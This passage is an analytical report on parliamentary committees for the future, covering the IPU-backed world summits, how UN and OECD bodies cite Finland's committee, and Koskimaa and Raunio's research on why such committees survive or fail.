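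Chile used its freedom as host to set the agenda. After a talk on deglobalisation and a session on the ethics of AI led by the Canadian philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, the programme turned to clean oceans, astronomy and digital hyperconnection, chosen as areas in which Chile is highly developed. A 45-minute session near the end evaluated the committees' influence on national legislation. Rodrigo Goñi Reyes of Uruguay and the Chilean senators Francisco Chahuán and Alfonso de Urresti spoke. Goñi Reyes and Chahuán had chaired their countries' committees, so both were judging work they had led. The chair was due to present the outcome document immediately after the session, and the document contains no findings from it.

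In that document, which the IPU published under the same title as the programme, the parliamentarians "shall endeavour" to do the following:

1. Build national capacity, through specialised government agencies, research funding, and consultation with scientists, companies and civil society.
2. Make anticipatory governance part of national development strategies, with regular reviews of long-term plans.
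3. Make societies fairer and more inclusive, by putting human rights first and giving the public, including marginalised groups, a say in planning.
4. Strengthen parliaments' own ability to use foresight, through committees, training and research services.
5. Act on issues that could shape the future significantly, including new technologies, and monitor the effects of legislation.
6. Cooperate with other parliaments, share lessons and hold another summit.

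The fourth group includes "establishing or strengthening committees of the future or similar structures" to address future challenges systematically. This is broader than the Montevideo wording because it is no longer limited to permanent committees. In the fifth group, the parliamentarians commit to passing laws on AI and other rapidly changing technologies. These laws should rest on human rights and leave room for innovation, but also reduce the dangers to people and society. There is no mention of AGI or of the UN convention that the Montevideo participants had wanted.

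The clause closest to Finnish practice is in the second group. It would oblige governments to report regularly to parliament on medium- and long-term strategic plans, and to answer for progress and setbacks. Finland has a similar arrangement in the Government Report on the Future. The document gives no source for the clause, so the resemblance may come from Finland or from ordinary ideas about parliamentary oversight. Members of parliament can now cite an international text when they ask their governments for such a report.

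### A fourth summit without a date

| | Helsinki | Montevideo | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12–13 October 2022 | 25–27 September 2023 | 13–14 January 2025 |
| Organisers | Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament of Uruguay and IPU | Senate of Chile and IPU |
| Open to | Invited committees | All national parliaments | All IPU member parliaments |
| Attendance | Finland and 12 guest committees | More than 300 people, about 70 parliaments | Not stated; room for 100 |
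| Plan for the next summit | Uruguay, October 2023 | Chile's offer for 2024 | Kenya and Morocco invited to bid |

None of the later summits took place in October. The Montevideo summit was held eleven months after the Helsinki one, and its participants still wanted a meeting "at least once a year". The Santiago summit followed almost sixteen months later, and its outcome document sets no interval.

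The way of choosing a host has changed too. In Helsinki the committees kept the decision to themselves and limited hosting to futures committees. The Santiago document invites "interested Parliaments (Kenya and Morocco)" to send a formal proposal to the IPU, which is to convene the next summit jointly with the host. The IPU brings staff, four working languages and access to nearly every parliament in the world, none of which the Finnish committee could offer every year. But the committees have given up some control over the summit, which has gone from a meeting of a small group with similar problems to one of many events on the IPU's calendar.

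No source reports that a fourth summit has taken place. The IPU's calendar of 23 October 2025 listed one for 2026, with the venue and dates to be confirmed. The entry was unchanged in the calendar the IPU's governing council approved on 19 April 2026. With only a few weeks of 2026 left, a summit this year looks unlikely. If Kenya or Morocco does host, the summit will move to Africa, where the Finns had found no futures committee in 2022.

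### Regional conferences and other follow-up

The futures committees of Latin America and the Caribbean also hold their own conferences. As part of the third, ParlAmericas arranged a two-hour online meeting on AI regulation for 15 September 2026. The agenda, ParlAmericas' *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), begins with a discussion of international principles and regulatory models, with speakers from UNESCO and the University of the Andes. Members from Argentina, Colombia, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay were then to compare their experience of legislating. Of these members, the agenda lists only Patrick Kemper of Paraguay as belonging to a committee with "future" in its name. As in Montevideo, the organisers had opened a futures committees' event to other legislators interested in AI.

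Some of the same people appear at several of these meetings. Goñi Reyes chaired Uruguay's futures committee when it hosted the world summit, spoke in Santiago, and was due to moderate the first discussion at the online meeting as president of his chamber. Glenn spoke in both Helsinki and Montevideo. This overlap is good evidence of a lasting network, especially in Latin America, though it may depend on a few committed individuals. The agendas are weaker evidence about laws, because they list planned speakers and topics, not what participants did afterwards.

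A few later documents refer directly to the summits. On 2 June 2023 the secretariat of the Danish parliament's 2030 network, a group concerned with the Sustainable Development Goals, sent its members the Helsinki statement for information only (2030-netværket, *Fælles erklæring om arbejdet i fremtidsudvalgene, vedtaget i Helsinki oktober 2022*, 2023). ParlAmericas went further and produced a guide to bringing the future into legislative work, which it describes as a follow-up to its own members' discussions, a United Nations Development Programme publication and the Santiago outcome document. The Santiago text therefore helped to produce practical advice, but the guide's existence doesn't show whether any legislature has used that advice.

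The IPU acted on the request from Montevideo to bring futures committees into its own debates by scheduling a panel on them for its October 2024 assembly, jointly with the association of parliaments' secretaries general. Its concept note for the panel credits Finland's "pioneering initiative" and estimates that "as many as 30 parliaments" now have similar committees. That would be twice the number of committees the Finns had invited to Helsinki two years earlier. But the IPU neither names the 30 nor defines what it counted, so the higher figure may reflect a looser definition rather than growth.

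## How UN bodies, the OECD and comparative researchers judge the model

Several international bodies, including the IPU, hold Finland up as an example. Some are referring to the Committee for the Future, some to futures committees in general, and others to Finland's whole foresight system, of which the committee is one part. Researchers who have compared the committees are less enthusiastic, and suspect that Finland's has lasted partly because it has so little power.

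### Citations by the United Nations and the IPU

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 plan for reforming international cooperation, that some countries had established "committees for the future or future generations commissioners". He suggested that other states could do the same, "building on these good practices". The passage names no country. It also groups committees of elected politicians with commissioners, single officials who speak for people not yet born, although parliaments have treated the two very differently.

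The United Nations policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), which Guterres issued ahead of the 2024 Summit of the Future, names the Finnish committee only in an endnote. The main text refers to parliamentary committees that act on behalf of future generations. The endnote lists 13 bodies, starting with Finland's, and describes the Finnish committee's task as generating dialogue with the government on major future problems and opportunities.

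Those 13 are the same committees that took part in the Helsinki summit five months earlier. They include Canada's industry and technology committee and the Economic Affairs Committee of Estonia's parliament, and few people would think of either without the Finnish guest list. The Brazilian Senate's futures committee, which had cancelled at the last minute, is missing. The next endnote cites the Finnish parliament's web page on the summit. The list is good evidence that Finland's invitations shaped how others see the field, but it is hardly an independent assessment. It is also out of date in places, since Israel appears among the countries with such bodies 17 years after its commissioner left office.

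The agreements of September 2024 have less to do with futures committees. In Action 55 of the Pact for the Future, states committed to deepening the UN's engagement with national parliaments (United Nations, 2025). This commitment concerns parliaments' role in UN business, not their internal organisation. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, identifies two concrete results of the accompanying Declaration on Future Generations: states took note of Guterres's proposal for a special envoy and agreed to review the declaration at a high-level meeting in 2028. Guterres had wanted states to endorse the envoy, whose duties would have included helping national committees learn from one another.

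The UN Development Programme has given parliaments more practical help, in a 2024 guide with insights from 15 countries. ParlAmericas' *Perspectiva de futuro en el trabajo parlamentario*, which builds on that guide, recommends either creating a futures committee or giving the work to an existing one, for instance through a subcommittee. Its examples are the committees of both chambers in Chile and those of Paraguay and Uruguay. A parliament that followed these examples would be learning from Finland only indirectly, if at all. International IDEA's report on future generations and climate change also recommends committees for the future in general, alongside less formal groups of members.

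Aceituno is more enthusiastic, describing futures committees as a "durable, proven governance model ripe for adoption" and Finland's as a recognised global model. Her table gives little support to "durable", because the only national bodies in it from before 2012, apart from Finland's, are Israel's and Mexico's, and both have ended.

The IPU credits Finland's example with inspiring the later committees. Its February 2025 case study notes that the Finnish committee's reports include resolutions that bind the government for the rest of its term. One report called for more youth participation, futures literacy in education, and new technology for the green transition. The resolutions give the committee real power because the government must report on what it has done about them. But they appear in the committee's formal replies to government reports, not in the projects that take up most of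 its time, and their aims are so broad that a government could report progress without changing course. The IPU also has an interest in the committees' success because it co-organised their last two summits.

### The OECD's criticism of Finnish foresight

Most of the OECD's praise is for the Finnish system as a whole. A 2019 OECD guide featured the Finnish model prominently, according to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*. Speakers at an OECD meeting of government foresight specialists that October presented the system as the "cutting edge".

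The OECD studied the Committee for the Future more closely and reported more criticism. *Towards an anticipatory innovation governance model in Finland* (2021) is an early report on how well the government explores and tests responses to possible futures. The researchers held one session for it during a meeting of the committee. The OECD's fuller account, *Assessment of the Finnish Governance system and its anticipatory capacity*, draws on 53 interviews and on ten sessions at which experts checked the findings. It calls the committee a key forum that helps to spread knowledge of foresight among politicians. But interviewees said that the committee has to rebuild some of its expertise when its members change after an election, and that it could have closer links with the permanent committees that work on major reforms.

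The most serious criticism concerned the ministries. A majority of those consulted strongly agreed that there was an "impact gap" between the foresight Finland produces and the government's use of it. Officials treated foresight as a side task. They preferred probable futures that fitted existing plans, and few of the results surprised anyone. One senior leader said that so few people worked on the reports that others in the ministry didn't know about them. Most interviewees also said that nobody had properly evaluated whether this work had any effect.

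The OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model in Finland* puts this gap first among six challenges for the government. The gap also matters for the committee, because if ministries seldom use the Government Report on the Future when they make plans, even an excellent reply from the committee may not change much.

The problem remains. The Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Capacity for Strategic Foresight and Anticipatory Innovation*, a 2024 assessment, found that the government had cut a research programme in the prime minister's office to save money and did not treat foresight as a basic skill when recruiting and training senior civil servants. The Long-term governance hub's *Towards Long-Term Governance*, a Finnish white paper written after the Summit of the Future, still described an impact gap alongside a "globally recognised foresight ecosystem". Finns worry about how little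 they use of the large body of foresight that foreigners admire.

### The comparative research

Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio of Tampere University in Finland published *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* in the European Journal of Futures Research in 2023. They began with the literature and official documents. In spring 2020 they emailed a survey to all 192 national legislatures, with separate versions for upper and lower chambers. Only 16% replied, despite several reminders, so the researchers also checked every parliament's website. This should have caught most permanent committees, but it could easily miss short-lived ones. For example, they found nothing about the commission that Mexico's lower house set up in 2004.

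Between summer 2021 and late spring 2022, they interviewed ten officials and members of parliament with long experience of the ten bodies they had identified, about one person per country. Such people can describe a committee's procedures reliably but are less well placed to judge its influence, and there was usually no second interviewee from the same country to contradict them.

The same project produced Koskimaa and Raunio's (2022) article on how the idea spread, *Expanding anticipatory governance to legislatures*. They found that the committees had spread slowly even though a pacesetter appeared early. Almost two decades passed between Finland's first temporary committee and Chile's. One might have expected other parliaments to copy such an impressive example sooner, so local conditions must have mattered a great deal.

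Later work from the project relies on this article for its statements about Finnish influence, but those statements are inconsistent. In *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) write in one place that the Finnish committee inspired most of the others and in another that it inspired "essentially all" of them. Among the founders' accounts, only those of Chile and Iceland fully support a claim of Finnish inspiration.

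Koskimaa and Raunio's *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020) examined the Finnish committee on its own. Their 2024 article draws on that study for two points: using outside experts lets the committee pass on some of its research costs, and its low public profile weakens its connection with ordinary citizens.

### Why a strong committee might not last

The main argument of *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* rests on the fact that only members of parliament can create a futures committee or keep one going. Even in Finland, the Eduskunta formally confirms the committee's existence at the start of each term. Members already exercise influence through party groups and specialised committees, and a committee free to take up any subject can intrude on all of them. The more power it has over legislation, the more reason those groups and committees have to weaken or abolish it.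 A committee that mostly writes reports can survive because it has too little power to threaten them, but this also means it will seldom change a law.

Even a harmless committee has to give busy members a reason to take part. In Finland, one reason is the committee's international reputation, which reflects well on the whole parliament. Other parliaments can't copy that reputation, because it rests largely on having been first. UN and OECD citations record the committee's success and, by adding to its reputation, also help to keep the committee going at home.

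Koskimaa and Raunio tested their argument on three bodies in Israel, Hungary and Argentina that no longer existed. The table compares these bodies with some of the committees already described and includes events since the study.

| | Form | Formal powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | One commissioner | Could attend committees, recommend laws and delay bills | 2001–2006 |
| Hungary | One ombudsman | Could investigate, comment on bills and potentially block decisions | 2008–2012, then a weaker post in another office |
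| Argentina | Senate commission | Advisory | A few months in 2019 |
| Iceland | Committee of members | Opinions on request, no bills | In parliament from 2021; last known mandate ended in 2025 |
| Finland | Committee of members | Replies to government reports, no bills | Since 1993 |
| Chile | Committee of members | Receives bills | Since 2012 |
| Lithuania | Committee of members | May draft laws; monitors long-term strategies | Since 2020 |

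Israel's commissioner, the judge Shlomo Shoham, could comment on anything except defence and foreign policy. He used his powers actively and quarrelled with senior members of the Knesset, many of whom thought those powers too broad. The office had also depended heavily on one politician, Tommy Lapid, who led the Shinui party and retired in 2006, the year Shoham's term ended. The Knesset appointed no successor and formally abolished the office in 2010.

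The Hungarian office had firmer foundations because a civic group had campaigned for it since the 1990s. Its ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, was responsible for protecting the right to a healthy environment. His interventions divided members of parliament, especially over their economic effects, and the office lost political support after the Fidesz party won a landslide in 2010. In 2012 it was weakened when it became part of the office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, though parliament still elects an ombudsman for future generations.

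These two cases fit the argument, but they differ from the Finnish model in more than the strength of their powers. Each put one person in a position to obstruct a majority, and Koskimaa and Raunio themselves observe that a single individual is bound to divide opinion in a parliament. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of strong powers from the effect of giving them to one official. Neither is evidence of what would happen to a strong committee with members from all the main parties.

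Argentina's Senate created a consultative commission in mid-2019 to study the future of work over the next 10 to 20 years. The commission held some of its planned meetings but never issued its report, and it ended when the government changed that December. It failed even though it was too weak to threaten anyone. Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that it lacked broad support among senators and a firm place in the exchanges between government and parliament.

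Later events make it harder to defend the simple argument that committees survive by being weak. Iceland's committee had little power and still received only a temporary mandate, so weakness doesn't guarantee survival. Lithuania's stronger committee has survived the only change of parliament it has faced, and no committee of members in the comparison has yet been ended because of its strength.

In a better version, which Koskimaa and Raunio also use, a body fails when it is too strong for the support it has. This is plausible but hard to test, because they could not measure how much support each body had. There is a risk of inferring weak support from a body's failure and then using it to explain that failure.

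### The foresight ecosystem

A futures committee can also draw support from outside parliament, from the country's foresight ecosystem, which is the network of ministries, universities, research institutes and civic groups that supply and use foresight. This network gives the committee experts to consult, an audience for its reports, and allies if someone proposes abolishing it. Finland had a society for futures studies from 1980, and a research centre opened in Turku in 1992, the year before the committee was created.

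Koskimaa and Raunio found such a network behind all ten surviving bodies. Estonia's central bank had housed a strategy centre from 2000, and the Philippines set up a national foresight centre seven years before its Senate committee. But a network does not ensure that politicians take an interest. About a third of Estonia's members of parliament take part in the Foresight Centre's project groups, yet only around 10% are actively interested in its work. South Korea has long invested in foresight, but its projects have remained vulnerable to changes of government.

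Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a committee can help build the network that later sustains it. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, Finland's system would probably not have become so well established without the committee. If so, a foreign parliament doesn't need a mature network before it creates a committee, but it shouldn't expect Finland's results at first. Heo and Seo, in *Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, compared Finland with Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea and found that foresight had different consequences in each country, which is another reason for caution.

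### Influence by other routes

Some influence would not appear in a study of laws. In their 2024 article, Koskimaa and Raunio looked for indirect routes in Finland, using 18 interviews with people from the committee, parliament's administration and the prime minister's office. They found three:

- The committee brings more people into foresight, including the opposition, and keeps the work going when governments change. In Sweden, by contrast, new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' projects.
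- It makes the government's long-term thinking public and open to challenge.
- It consults citizens more openly than ordinary Finnish committees, which guard their secrecy.

Former members may carry the committee's ideas into later posts. Jyrki Katainen, a former chair of the committee, was prime minister from 2011 to 2014, and Juha Sipilä, a former member, held the post from 2015 to 2019. Interviewees said both continued to promote themes they had encountered on the committee. They may well be right, but future prime ministers learn from many sources, and interviews cannot show how either man would have governed without the committee. The interviewees also worked in or close to the system they were praising. The researchers acknowledge that the committee's direct effects on policy have been "selective at best" and are hard to separate from those of the wider network or of ordinary work in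 the ministries.

Chile's committee more directly challenges the idea that influence shortens a committee's life. It has lasted well over a decade while handling bills and helping to change the constitution. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* suggests that established politicians probably don't find its work very threatening. This is probably because it has its own field, science and technology, and so takes less work from other committees than a body with an unlimited remit would. The conflict between influence and survival may therefore be strongest for committees that follow Finland's broad remit most closely.

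The Philippines may be a second counterexample. The IPU credits the Senate's committee with leading efforts to set up futures offices in the departments of education, health, and science and technology, and to secure money for foresight across the government. Like the Finnish committee's achievements, these are changes to how the government prepares for the future, and they don't show that any policy turned out differently. Much of the activity also depends on one senator, Pia Cayetano, and a similar dependence left Israel's commissioner vulnerable.

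Finland may soon provide its own test of the argument. If the argument is right, other committees will resist the Committee for the Future more if the Eduskunta grants it the right to bring matters to the plenary. Koskimaa and Raunio discuss a much larger change proposed by the political theorist Simon Caney, who would have a Finnish-style committee scrutinise every policy initiative that comes before parliament. Other committees would have far more reason to fear that change.

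Neither the 2023 study nor the 2024 one measures effects on policy. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* proposes comparing countries whose parliaments take part in foresight with countries that leave it to the executive. That would be a much better test than asking committees about their own success, though it would rely on about ten very different bodies, and all but Finland's are less than 15 years old. Koskimaa and Raunio do not think every parliament needs to copy Finland. A parliament could require each government bill to include an assessment of its long-term effects, or have its existing committees spend part of each year on scenarios.
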